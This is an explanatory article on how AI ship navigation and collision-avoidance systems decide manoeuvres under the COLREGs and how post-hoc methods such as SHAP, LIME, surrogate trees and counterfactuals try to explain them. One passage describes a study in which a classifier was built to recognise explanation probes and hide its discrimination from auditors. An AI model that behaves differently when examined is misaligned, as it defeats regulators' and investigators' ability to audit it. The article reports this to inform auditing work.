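# Explaining and Tracing the Decisions of AI Ship Navigation and Collision-Avoidance Systems

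## How ships avoid collisions, and why a trained network's choice is hard to explain

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship with functions that run automatically or under remote control, with or without crew on board. Its autonomous navigation system is the equipment and software that detect traffic, plan manoeuvres and steer the ship. Parts of that system now use neural networks, mathematical functions with thousands or millions of internal numbers that a computer sets by training on examples or in simulation. Companies already sell networks that detect vessels in camera images, but networks that choose how to manoeuvre to avoid a collision are still mostly confined to research.

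When such a ship collides, investigators, courts and regulators will ask why it turned or failed to turn. With conventional software, an engineer can usually read the program and find the lines responsible. A trained network instead computes its choice from numbers, none of which alone represents a rule or another ship. Researchers have proposed four approaches to this problem: explain the network's output afterwards with a separate method, build a system whose reasons people can read directly, rely on testing and mathematical proof, or record each decision so that someone can replay it.

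The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, approved its first global safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. This MASS Code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for a binding version. The final draft incorporated the existing collision rules by reference, so an autonomous ship has to satisfy rules written for human eyes, ears and judgement.

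### The rules of an encounter

Those rules are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, which date from 1972 and took effect in 1977. They apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate, according to IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. The full text appears in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026). About eight of the rules govern an encounter between two ships under engine power.

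Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight, hearing and all other available means. Under Rule 7, the crew must use every available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision. They must treat the risk as real if they are in doubt or if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. They must not make assumptions from "scanty" information, especially radar information. Rule 8 requires them to respond positively and in ample time, with a change large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. They should avoid a series of small changes.

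Each ship's duty depends on how the two ships approach each other. Ships that meet head-on must both turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of the other. A ship is overtaking when it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line at right angles to the hull). The overtaking ship must keep clear until it is past and clear, and a later change in bearing does not turn the encounter into a crossing.

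The ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take "early and substantial action". The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed under Rule 17, which makes it predictable. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and it must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel cannot prevent the collision alone. Each ship therefore has to judge what the other is doing to act correctly.

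These rules apply to ships in sight of one another. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither ship has the stand-on role. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge the risk of collision and, if there is one, take avoiding action in ample time.

The COLREGs contain few figures. They don't specify how many minutes count as "ample time" or how many metres make a "safe distance", and Rule 2 allows ships to depart from any of the rules when immediate danger makes it necessary. Good officers use experience to fill these gaps, but programmers have to choose numbers. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of the field, lists translating the COLREGs into algorithms as one of the continuing difficulties of autonomous collision avoidance.

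### One crossing, worked through

Two quantities carry most of the arithmetic. The distance at the closest point of approach (DCPA) is how near two ships will come if both hold course and speed, and the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to get there. DCPA measures how bad the encounter could be and TCPA how urgent it is. Write r for the other ship's position relative to own ship, and v for its velocity relative to own ship. Then:

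TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|

Suppose own ship steers north at 12 knots. The other ship, which navigators call the target, is 4 nautical miles east and 4 miles north, and it steers west at 11 knots. The target's relative position is (4, 4). Its relative velocity is (−11, −12), because it moves west at 11 knots while own ship moves north at 12. The product r · v is −44 − 48 = −92, and |v|² is 121 + 144 = 265. TCPA is therefore 92/265 of an hour, or 20.8 minutes. By then own ship has gone 4.17 miles north and the target 3.82 miles west, so they are about 0.25 miles (roughly 455 metres) apart.

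The bearing test also shows a risk of collision, because the target's bearing barely changes, from 45 degrees to 47 degrees in ten minutes, while the range falls from 5.7 miles to 2.9. Because the target is on own ship's starboard side, own ship must give way. If neither ship acts, own ship will cross about a third of a mile ahead of the target.

The same formulas show what various responses would achieve, on the simplification that each change of course or speed is instantaneous.

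| Own ship's action | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0.25 | Crosses ahead of the target |
| Turns 5° to starboard at once | 0.02 (about 40 metres) | Collision or very near miss |
| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.33 | Passes astern |
| Turns 30° to starboard after ten minutes | 0.58 | Passes astern |
| Slows to 6 knots at once | 1.60 | Passes astern |
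| Turns 10° to port at once | 0.78 | Crosses ahead of the target |

A small turn to starboard, the expected direction, is the worst of the six options, because own ship would initially pass ahead of the target and has to turn through the collision course before it can pass astern. The turn to port triples the passing distance but goes against Rule 15, since it takes the ship across the target's bow. Delaying the 30-degree turn by ten minutes reduces its margin by more than half. A complete explanation of the good manoeuvre would have to include the rule, the geometry and the timing together.

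DCPA and TCPA are also limited because they assume that neither ship alters course, even though one of them ought to. In heavier traffic, the two figures may no longer be accurate enough by themselves, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues in *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*. They add that researchers now also use distance, bearing and the ratio of the ships' speeds.

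### From sensor to rudder

An autonomous navigation system does this work in stages, starting with sensing. Radar gives range and bearing. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) provides the identity, position, course and speed that other ships broadcast by radio. Cameras cover what neither picks up. Rule 5 requires a lookout by hearing as well as sight, but The Maritime Executive reported that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or hails over VHF radio.

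Detection and fusion turn the raw signals into a list of ships. A detector finds vessels in the camera image, and a tracker combines these detections with the radar and AIS reports into one estimate of position and velocity for each ship. The tracker is often a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where a ship should be, compares the prediction with the next measurement and corrects the prediction by a weighted part of the difference. It also estimates its own error.

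Next comes risk assessment, usually by formula: DCPA, TCPA, or a "ship domain", a zone around the ship that others should stay out of.

Designs differ most at the next stage, the choice of manoeuvre. A rule-based planner classifies the encounter and applies the matching rule. The velocity obstacle method rules out every combination of course and speed that would lead to a collision. Model predictive control predicts the ship's motion some way ahead and searches for the commands with the lowest total penalty, which can include penalties for breaking rules. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each method. Velocity obstacles can produce oscillating decisions, predictive control needs heavy computation on board, and a planner that sorts encounters by bearing sector can change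 its recommended manoeuvre abruptly when a ship drifts over a sector boundary. The alternative to all of these is a learned policy, a trained network that turns what the system observes into a steering or speed command.

In the last step, control, an autopilot converts the chosen heading and speed into rudder and engine orders, as autopilots have long done on ordinary ships.

An autonomous navigation system sold in 2025 or 2026 probably uses a trained network for detection and formulas, rules or optimisation for the later stages, though individual products may differ. How much of each system is learned is only partly known, because manufacturers keep their designs to themselves. The evidence is firmest for detection. *VerifAI* (Stach, Koch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 18 systems on or near the market and found that all of them relied on cameras, whose images need AI-based processing. The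 evidence for the later stages is indirect. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) states that rule-based versions of the COLREGs have traditionally dominated autonomous navigation at sea, and Zhang and colleagues describe model-based planning and control as still common on unmanned vessels.

Cui and colleagues trained a policy entirely in simulation and then used it to steer a 17-ton unmanned vessel through congested open water, to their knowledge the first success on a vessel of that size. The policy uses AIS, radar and charts to choose among 18 headings. Success rates in simulation are still well below what a shipowner would want. Wang and colleagues report that their method avoided collision in 91.3 per cent of cases during training, and Zhang and colleagues report 82.0 per cent success with ten other ships present, more than their network had been trained with.

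Several of these designs are hybrids, which makes it harder to tell which component chose the manoeuvre. In Sim2Sea, a velocity-obstacle check removes unsafe headings before the network's output is used. Zhang and colleagues add a step after the network that adjusts its command to meet a safety condition. The command sent to the rudder may therefore differ from the network's original output.

### How trial and error produces a policy

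Most learned manoeuvring uses deep reinforcement learning. A network acts in simulation and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to maximise its total score. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) document one example well in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agent (the usual word for a controller trained this way) follows a planned path and keeps clear of traffic under Rules 14 to 16. They left out Rules 6 and 8, on safe speed and on action to avoid collision, because they considered them particularly hard to quantify. The ship is a simulated 1:70 scale model of a supply vessel on a sea without wind, current or waves.

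At every time step, the software builds the *state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation. Six of them describe the ship and its path: forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn, distance off the path and two measures of heading error. The rest come from simulated rangefinders all around the hull. The software divides their field of view into sectors and, for each sector, records one number for how close the obstacles are and two for the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle.

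The network takes in the state and puts out an *action*, which here means a forward thrust and a turning force. The simulator moves all the ships forward one step. Then a formula pays out the *reward*, a single number for how good the result was. Unless there has been a collision, which brings a fixed penalty, the reward is:

r = λ × (path reward) + (1 − λ) × (avoidance penalty) + (small constant penalty for time)

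The factor λ sets the balance between staying on the path and staying clear of obstacles. The avoidance penalty for other ships is ten times a collision risk index between 0 and 1. The index is a weighted sum of four terms: a combination of DCPA and TCPA (0.3), the target's bearing (0.2), its distance (0.3) and its speed of approach (0.2). Starting from values in the literature, which favoured DCPA and TCPA, Larsen and colleagues shifted weight to the other terms until the agent behaved as they wanted. They added the approach-speed term because without it the index did not deter the agent from crossing ahead of other ships.

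Training repeats the cycle over thousands of simulated voyages and makes actions that led to high totals more likely. The total is the discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. After roughly 4,000 voyages, the agent's collision rate was close to zero. In separate tests with one other ship, it behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each of three encounters: head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port. The starting angles varied by only five degrees either way, and according to the paper, nothing guarantees the same behaviour in more complex situations.

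Some reinforcement-learning methods make the network estimate the future total separately for each possible action. This estimate is the *Q-value*, and it obeys a simple relation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × the highest Q available in the next state]

The ship then takes the action with the highest Q. The network's Q-values at least rank the manoeuvres it did not choose. Larsen and colleagues' agent provides no such ranking because it uses proximal policy optimisation, in which one network outputs the action and another estimates the value of the situation as a whole.

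The risk index is used only in training, as part of the reward. This matters to anyone who later wants to explain a decision. A navigator could read the index's four terms and dispute their weights, but the finished policy neither receives nor outputs the index, DCPA or TCPA. Whatever the network learned from the index is stored somewhere in its parameters.

### Where the reasons go

The weights are the most familiar reason a network's choice is hard to explain. A network with 50 inputs, two internal layers of 64 units and two outputs, which is small by current standards, has 7,554 adjustable numbers, and most or all of them contribute to every command. An engineer who has the file can print every number and repeat the calculation exactly. But no quantity in the printout is labelled "crossing vessel to starboard", so it doesn't give a reason in the sense that a navigator would use the word.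 This is why Stach and colleagues give the neural network as their prominent example of a black box.

The reward also makes a network's choice hard to explain, because it adds unlike things into one total. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) trains on the sum of seven components, including progress to the goal, control effort, speed and COLREGs compliance. *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (2026) combines safety with fuel and timeliness. If a ship trained on such a sum holds its course two minutes too long, the fuel term may have been too heavy, the collision penalty may have been too light, or the network may have learned that part of the problem badly. Training used the total, and nobody can tell from the total which of these happened. Model predictive control also adds up weighted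 costs, but an engineer can recalculate each cost for each candidate manoeuvre as it stood at that moment. In a learned policy, the trade-off was made during training, across thousands of encounters with other ships.

An action's benefit can also come long after the action. In the worked crossing, a 30-degree turn takes the ship off its path at once, but the benefit arrives almost 17 minutes later. The immediate reward for the right action can be worse than for the wrong one, so an explanation that covers only the present moment will not justify it. Rule compliance is harder still, because judging it requires the whole sequence of both ships' movements. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* deals with this by scoring compliance with a version of the rules that a program can check step by step, because a score only at the end would make learning much harder.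 This is sensible, but it means the network has trained on a stand-in for the rule, and a gap between the two could affect its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

Inputs also interact. In the table for the worked crossing, a small starboard turn makes matters worse and a larger one makes them much better. Similarly, how much the target's speed matters depends on its bearing, its distance and own ship's course. Any figure for how much the target's speed contributed to the decision therefore changes with what one assumes about the other inputs.

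Each command also affects what the network observes next. A ship that turns late, for example, has less room to avoid a collision. An explanation of the last rudder order before a collision could therefore be accurate but leave out an easy turn that was available fifteen minutes earlier. In Sim2Sea, even a single command depends on a sequence of past observations, which the network uses to infer currents and momentum.

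Errors in perception reach the planner with nothing to mark them as errors. If the tracker in the worked crossing puts the target's speed at 12 knots when the true speed is 11, the calculated DCPA drops to zero. At 13 knots, the target appears to be the ship that will pass ahead. Trackers also estimate their own uncertainty, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a tracker may understate its error when the filter's assumptions about noise do not match the real sensors, and at sea nobody has the true error to compare it with. Information can also be lost before it reaches the network. The agent of Larsen and colleagues receives the velocity of only the nearest moving ship in each sector, so a second ship behind it, or the size of the first, may never reach the network. Its sensors also stop at 1,500 metres, so in the worked crossing it would register the target less than three minutes before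 the closest approach. Studying the network cannot recover a ship that was absent from its input. This difficulty is not specific to networks, since a rule-based planner given the same bad track would also go wrong without warning.

A software update can replace the network whose decision needs explaining. An investigator who boards a ship some weeks after a fatal accident may find a different version from the one that was running at the time. When a programmer edits a conventional program, comparing the two versions shows which lines changed. Retraining, however, can alter nearly every number in a network, and the new version may handle the same encounter correctly for reasons unrelated to the old version's failure. Stach and colleagues list a software update among the typical grounds for auditing a system again.

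### What a watchkeeper can explain

Investigators cannot read an officer's brain either, so the comparison with a network has to rest on what the officer can explain afterwards. An officer can tell an inquiry when they first noticed the other ship, that they took it for a crossing vessel, that they expected it to hold its course, and that they meant to pass astern. The COLREGs use the same terms. The inquiry can question the officer about this account, check it against the radar recording and the testimony of others on the bridge, and ask an experienced master whether a competent person would have thought the same.

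The officer's account may still be wrong. People misremember, they describe a confused few minutes as if they had followed a plan, and an officer who faces punishment has a reason to give a favorable account. Nobody can rerun the same ten minutes to find out what the officer would have done if the other ship's lights had been brighter.

If someone has kept the inputs and the exact software version, an engineer can rerun an encounter through the network, brighten the lights or move the other ship, and see whether the command changes. Unlike an officer's account, the result doesn't depend on memory or a wish to protect a career. But an inquiry cannot get a statement of intention from a network as it can from an officer. An officer who says "I thought she was going to turn" gives evidence of an expectation, which the inquiry can test for reasonableness. A policy like the one Larsen and colleagues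 trained contains no separate forecast of the other ship's behaviour, so there may be no expectation to test.

### Three inquiries, three questions

A serious collision can lead to three proceedings that examine the same facts. One is a safety investigation, an official inquiry that looks for the causes of the collision and ways to prevent another, without apportioning blame. Finding that the network turned too late is only a start. Investigators also need to know whether the tracker had lost the other ship, whether training had ever included such an encounter, and whether someone on board or ashore could have intervened, because each problem would need a different remedy.

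A court has to decide who is liable for the damage. Rule 2 of the COLREGs frames this as a question of neglect. The rules do not exonerate a vessel, her owner, master or crew from the consequences of failing to comply with them, or of failing to take a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen or the special circumstances would require. A judge can often establish a breach of Rule 15 from the two ships' tracks, without examining the software. It is harder to decide whose neglect it was. An owner who had notice that the system turned late in crossings is in a different position from one who had none, and Rule 2 does not list the software's maker among the parties it covers.

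A regulator has to decide whether this type of system is safe enough to approve, or to leave in service on every vessel that carries it. Stach and colleagues argue that an auditing authority should establish whether a system functions properly, by feeding it test data and measuring the outputs, and need not establish how it works inside. After a collision, an authority taking this approach would run the version that was on board through similar crossings. If that version failed, the authority would decide what the other ships running it must do until a corrected version had passed.

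## The case for explaining a trained network after the fact

A shipowner whose vessels already carry a trained network cannot go back and choose a more readable design. If one of those ships collides, people will have to work out afterwards why the network produced its output, or do without an explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's output that a separate method produces after training. Such explanations suit the vessel detectors now on the market because these detectors work on camera images, and it is hard to write readable rules for finding a ship among millions of pixels.

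The same argument applies to networks that choose manoeuvres. Its supporters would let engineers build whichever policy avoids the most collisions, because a policy that people can understand but that steers slightly worse will eventually lead to the loss of a ship. Most encounters end safely and nobody asks about them. When somebody does ask, an expert can fit the explanation to the question. For example, an investigator may care about the target's speed and a judge about its bearing. Many of the methods also use only the network's inputs and outputs, so an outside expert needs a working copy but not the maker's source code.

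### How the methods work

The simplest procedure, called perturbation, is to change one input, such as the target's speed, and rerun the network to see whether the command changes. But changing inputs one at a time misses any effect that depends on two of them changing together.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021) describes LIME and SHAP as two of the most prominent methods. Both change many inputs at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many variations on the situation and runs each through the network. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results, with the variations closest to the original counting most. The weights in the formula are the explanation. The formula is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the network, and it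 holds only for situations close to the original.

Someone has to choose how wide that neighbourhood is. In the worked crossing, DCPA shrinks as the target's speed rises from 11 knots to 12, then grows again. A straight line fitted between 10.5 and 11.5 knots shows DCPA falling by about 0.26 miles per knot. A line fitted from 8 to 14 knots is half as steep and does not show the reversal.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players who contributed unequally. It treats the inputs as the players and the output as the payout. Suppose a controller has two yes-or-no features: whether DCPA is small, and whether the target is to starboard. It orders 0 degrees of helm with neither feature, 2 with small DCPA alone, 1 with a starboard target alone and 10 with both. SHAP calculates each feature's share by adding the features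 in every possible order and averaging the change in helm when that feature is added.

| Order | Small DCPA adds | Starboard target adds |
|---|---|---|
| Small DCPA first | 2 | 8 |
| Starboard target first | 9 | 1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The shares add up to the 10 degrees of helm, but they don't show how much of the turn depends on both features being present. The features' separate effects total only 3 degrees. The other 7 appear only when both are present, and the method splits those 7 equally. A second controller that orders 5.5 degrees for small DCPA alone, 4.5 for a starboard target alone and 10 for both would have identical shares. Yet when a ship on the port side is about to pass close, the first controller orders 2 degrees and the second orders 5.5.

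With n inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are present. A network needs a value for every input, so SHAP replaces the missing ones with values from other situations and averages the results. Eight inputs give 256 combinations and twenty give more than a million, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of them.

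Gradient methods use the network's internal calculations to find the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. A saliency map displays the gradients as bright patches on an image. Integrated gradients, a refinement, starts from a baseline input that carries no information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies each input's average by the difference between its real and baseline values. For a ship, the baseline might be an empty sea, though other choices are defensible.

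The invented controller shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose each feature varies smoothly from 0 to 1 and the helm is 2a + b + 7ab, where a stands for small DCPA and b for a starboard target. This formula matches all four invented values.

| Method, applied to the 10-degree turn | Small DCPA | Starboard target |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to an empty situation | 2 | 1 |
| Remove the feature from the full situation | 9 | 8 |
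| Gradient at the full situation | 9 | 8 |
| LIME on the four combinations, from widest to narrowest neighbourhood | 5.5 to 9 | 4.5 to 8 |
| SHAP | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the situation that would have altered the output, rather than dividing credit among the features. For example, had the target been to port, the helm would have been 2 degrees instead of 10. Because commands to a ship vary continuously, the person asking has to specify how different the output must be. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) does this by setting a range, then looking for an altered input, close to the original, for which the network's command falls within that range. One such question is "What is the smallest change that would have kept the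 helm to 2 degrees or less?" The answer shows how the features combine, which the Shapley shares do not. Removing either feature is enough with the first invented controller, while the second requires removing both.

### Imitating a docking agent

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tried these methods on a network that docks a ship. Rørvik trained the network in a simulation of Trondheim harbour, using proximal policy optimisation, as Larsen and colleagues did. The trained network brings a vessel to its berth from up to 400 metres away. The results transfer only in part to collision avoidance, because this docking task doesn't involve COLREGs or a second ship whose intentions matter.

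The network receives nine inputs. Three give the berth's position and heading relative to the ship, three give the ship's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn, and two give the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The ninth indicates whether the ship has touched anything. The five outputs set the force and angle of two swivelling thrusters at the stern and the force of a tunnel thruster at the bow. Two layers of 400 units connect the inputs to the outputs, giving the network about 166,000 adjustable numbers.

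Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas imitated this network with a linear model tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input, such as whether the berth is more than 50 metres ahead. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which gives each thruster command as a weighted sum of the inputs. To grow the tree, an algorithm collects situations and the network's commands in them, then tries a range of thresholds on each input. It chooses the split where weighted sums fitted separately to each side match the network's commands with the smallest squared error. It repeats this until the tree reaches a set number of leaves. Because the limit is on leaves, not depth, the tree can grow deep near the quay, where the handling is intricate, and stay shallow in open water.

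The first tree had 681 leaves. Across 1,000 simulated voyages, its commands differed from the network's by an average of 7.6 to 9.3 per cent of each thruster's range. When the tree steered the ship itself, it failed about 3 per cent more often than the network. In most of the runs where only the tree failed, the two still behaved similarly. They differed most in runs where the network itself failed, which is a problem for investigators because those are the runs that lead to inquiries. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that the tree may have had too little data from such runs, or that the network may never have learned a proper strategy for those starting positions. They add that a growing gap between tree and network could serve as an alarm.

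A second study improved the match. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) made the algorithm test inputs in a fixed order, starting with position and heading, then obstacles, then speeds. They built their dataset from 1,000 starting points and held 150 back for the final test. The best new tree had 312 leaves and average errors of 1.3 to 2.15 per cent, compared with 3.8 to 7.8 per cent for a 467-leaf tree built without the fixed order. Build time for a 50-leaf tree fell from 171 seconds to 118.

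Some errors are much larger than those averages. The standard deviation of the errors is two to three times their average size, compared with about 1.25 times for normally distributed errors. So the tree's output is usually very close to the network's but occasionally far from it. The text and captions are inconsistent about which trees completed one difficult run, but the paper concludes that the network still docks better than any of the trees. A 312-leaf tree is also too large for a person to understand as a whole, as Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge, though a person can follow any single path through it.

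The tree's main advantage over SHAP is speed. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applied SHAP, LIME and linear model trees to the same agent, and the group's later work cites it as evidence that some methods struggle to run in real time. This is probably because the methods require different amounts of computation. Once built, the 312-leaf tree needs at most twelve comparisons and five short formulas, whereas SHAP may need up to 256 combinations of its eight usable inputs, with many substitute values for each.

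To turn a leaf into an explanation, the method multiplies each input by its weight in the formula and divides by the total size of all such products, which gives that input's share of the command. However, the tests that led to the leaf get no credit, even though they selected the formula, and a leaf that always gives the same command offers no explanation. An input that happens to be zero also gets a zero share, however sharply the command would change if that input changed. For example, heading would appear to have no influence when a ship is perfectly aligned with its berth.

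Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for seafarers. The developer's version plots every input, command and share at every step of a voyage, and shades the steps where the tree's command differs from the network's. It takes a long time to read. The seafarer's version draws the thruster forces on a picture of the ship and merges the inputs into four: distance to the berth, speed, obstacle and heading. It adds up the sizes of the shares across all five commands, so a seafarer can see that the obstacle mattered but not in which direction it influenced the commands. This version also omits the shading, which was the viewer's only warning that the explanation may be wrong. The study proposed both designs but did not test them on users.

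The group then used the tree to find counterfactuals. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that searches the leaves nearest to the current situation for a small change of input that produces a large change of command. The method then gives the altered situation to the network and reports the network's command, not the tree's. As a result, even a poor tree cannot produce a false statement about the network, though it can miss a smaller or more informative change. The docking search took 0.036 seconds on average on a laptop processor.

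Some of the altered situations were physically impossible. In a test with a swinging pendulum, the method sometimes moved the tip to a point that the rod could not reach. Gjærum and colleagues solved this by describing the pendulum by its angle, but they expected a solution for the docking agent to be much harder. Collision avoidance has the same problem because DCPA follows from the two ships' positions and velocities. A counterfactual that doubles DCPA without changing any position or velocity describes an encounter that cannot happen.

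### Later work

Remman and Lekkas addressed the problem of impossible situations in a 2025 study of a small wheeled robot, whose trained network steers using 180 laser distance readings. An existing method altered the readings one by one and produced noise that no real room would create. Their method places circles and rectangles around the robot, calculates what the laser would measure, and searches for an arrangement that makes the network give the requested command. When they asked what would make the robot reverse, the method produced a plausible layout of obstacles. They also rebuilt some of the layouts with cardboard boxes to test the real robot. The agent of Larsen and colleagues also observes traffic through rangefinders, so the approach could extend to ships, but the added shapes would have to look and move like ships.

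SHAP has remained popular despite the computation it requires. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the feature attribution studies it covers use SHAP, and describes a variant, Causal SHAP, that accounts for dependence between inputs. In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) applied SHAP to a wheeled robot and found that it often turned for reasons a person would recognise, such as an obstacle on the left. The robot had also learned to use information that made no sense to a human, and they suspected that it had adapted too closely to one map, which a developer could test by changing the map.

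Work on tree-based imitation has also continued. *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (Green and Sheppard, 2024) found that pruning a fully grown tree brought its Q-values closer to those of the agent it imitated. A review of explanation in robotics, *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), still cites the docking group's counterfactuals as a way to handle several continuous outputs at once.

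Recent work on ships has partly moved away from neural networks. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) explains the decisions of a predictive planner that scores each candidate manoeuvre on seven costs, including collision risk and COLREGs compliance. The method compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, such as a turn to port, and reports the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre had the largest advantage. It generates the explanation after the planner has decided, but uses the same costs the planner used.

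### Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output, not how plausible it sounds. Critics have challenged the faithfulness of post-hoc methods, first because the methods disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They found that popular methods often ranked features differently, and that users had no principled way to choose between the rankings. In a lawsuit, each side's expert could use a respectable method and identify a different cause.

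Defenders can answer that the methods measure different things, and that every pair of numbers in the table for the invented controller is correct. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* distinguishes an input's direct influence through the model from an importance that also counts its links with other inputs. By the second measure, an input that the network barely uses can score highly. Investigators who fixed their question first would remove much of the disagreement. This is a good answer, but few people who look at a bar chart of "importance" know which measure it shows. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a thesis on ship path-following, found that tree-based shares looked comparable to SHAP's, but such agreement is only mild reassurance because two methods can share a mistaken assumption.

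A more basic test of saliency maps is whether they depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. Maps that reflect what a network has learned should change drastically. Plain gradients passed, but maps from some popular methods barely changed, and those methods behaved much like edge detectors. In a camera image at sea, such a map would outline a ship convincingly whatever the detector had learned. Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the failures may be artefacts of the image tasks in the test. Even if they are right, the check takes little computation, and nobody should present a saliency map in court without running it.

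A dishonest maker could also rig the result. LIME and SHAP often create unrealistic variations, so in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that recognised these variations and gave unbiased results on them, while discriminating on real cases. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas point out that unrealistic variations can mislead even without dishonesty, because the network has to respond to situations unlike anything in its training. Counterfactuals built from realistic encounters would largely prevent both problems, provided that the expert has the exact software that was on board and not a specially prepared copy.

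The mathematical objection is harder to answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines methods whose shares add up to the output and combine linearly, including SHAP and integrated gradients. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of model, these shares can be no better than random guessing for some questions about how the model would behave if its inputs changed. The two invented controllers illustrate the problem, since they behave differently despite having identical shares. The paper also contains the best reply, which is that running the model many times can answer a clearly defined question better than the elaborate attribution methods can. Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept this, but they must then give up the idea that a list of shares is the explanation.

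Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining trained networks after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network everywhere could replace it. Even if an explanation is right nine times in ten, the user cannot tell when it is wrong. She also disputes that interpretable models perform worse, particularly where the inputs are already meaningful quantities, as range, bearing and speed are.

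The docking studies support Rudin more than one might expect. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues write that a sufficiently accurate tree could replace the network, and that its explanations would then be guaranteed correct. Their tree was not good enough to do so, which is weak evidence that the network's extra complexity was useful, because the algorithm built the tree to copy the network and not to dock well. Defenders of post-hoc methods can also argue that an approximation with a measured error is useful, and that Rudin's advice comes too late for equipment already on board.

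Her argument is strongest against surrogates and shares. It is much weaker against a counterfactual that an engineer has run through the network itself, because the result is an observation of what the network does, not an approximation. For new manoeuvring systems, though, she is right to put the burden of proof on the maker. A maker who wants to install an unreadable policy should show that it avoids collisions that a readable one does not. The natural comparison would be with networks designed to show how they reach their decisions.

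### What an investigator could infer

An investigator can reasonably use a list of shares from SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients to decide what to test next. If the list gives the target's speed a large share, the investigator should vary the speed and see what happens. The findings should not present the list as the cause of the turn. None of these methods can support a finding such as "The system turned late because it gave too little weight to the target's speed."

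A surrogate tree is more trustworthy at some moments than at others. An engineer can use the recorded inputs to compare the tree's command with the network's at each step before the collision. If the commands match, the tree's formula is a possible explanation of the network's command, but if they diverge, its explanation is worthless for that moment, however small its average error. Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, likewise states that the validity of the explanation depends on how closely the tree resembles the network.

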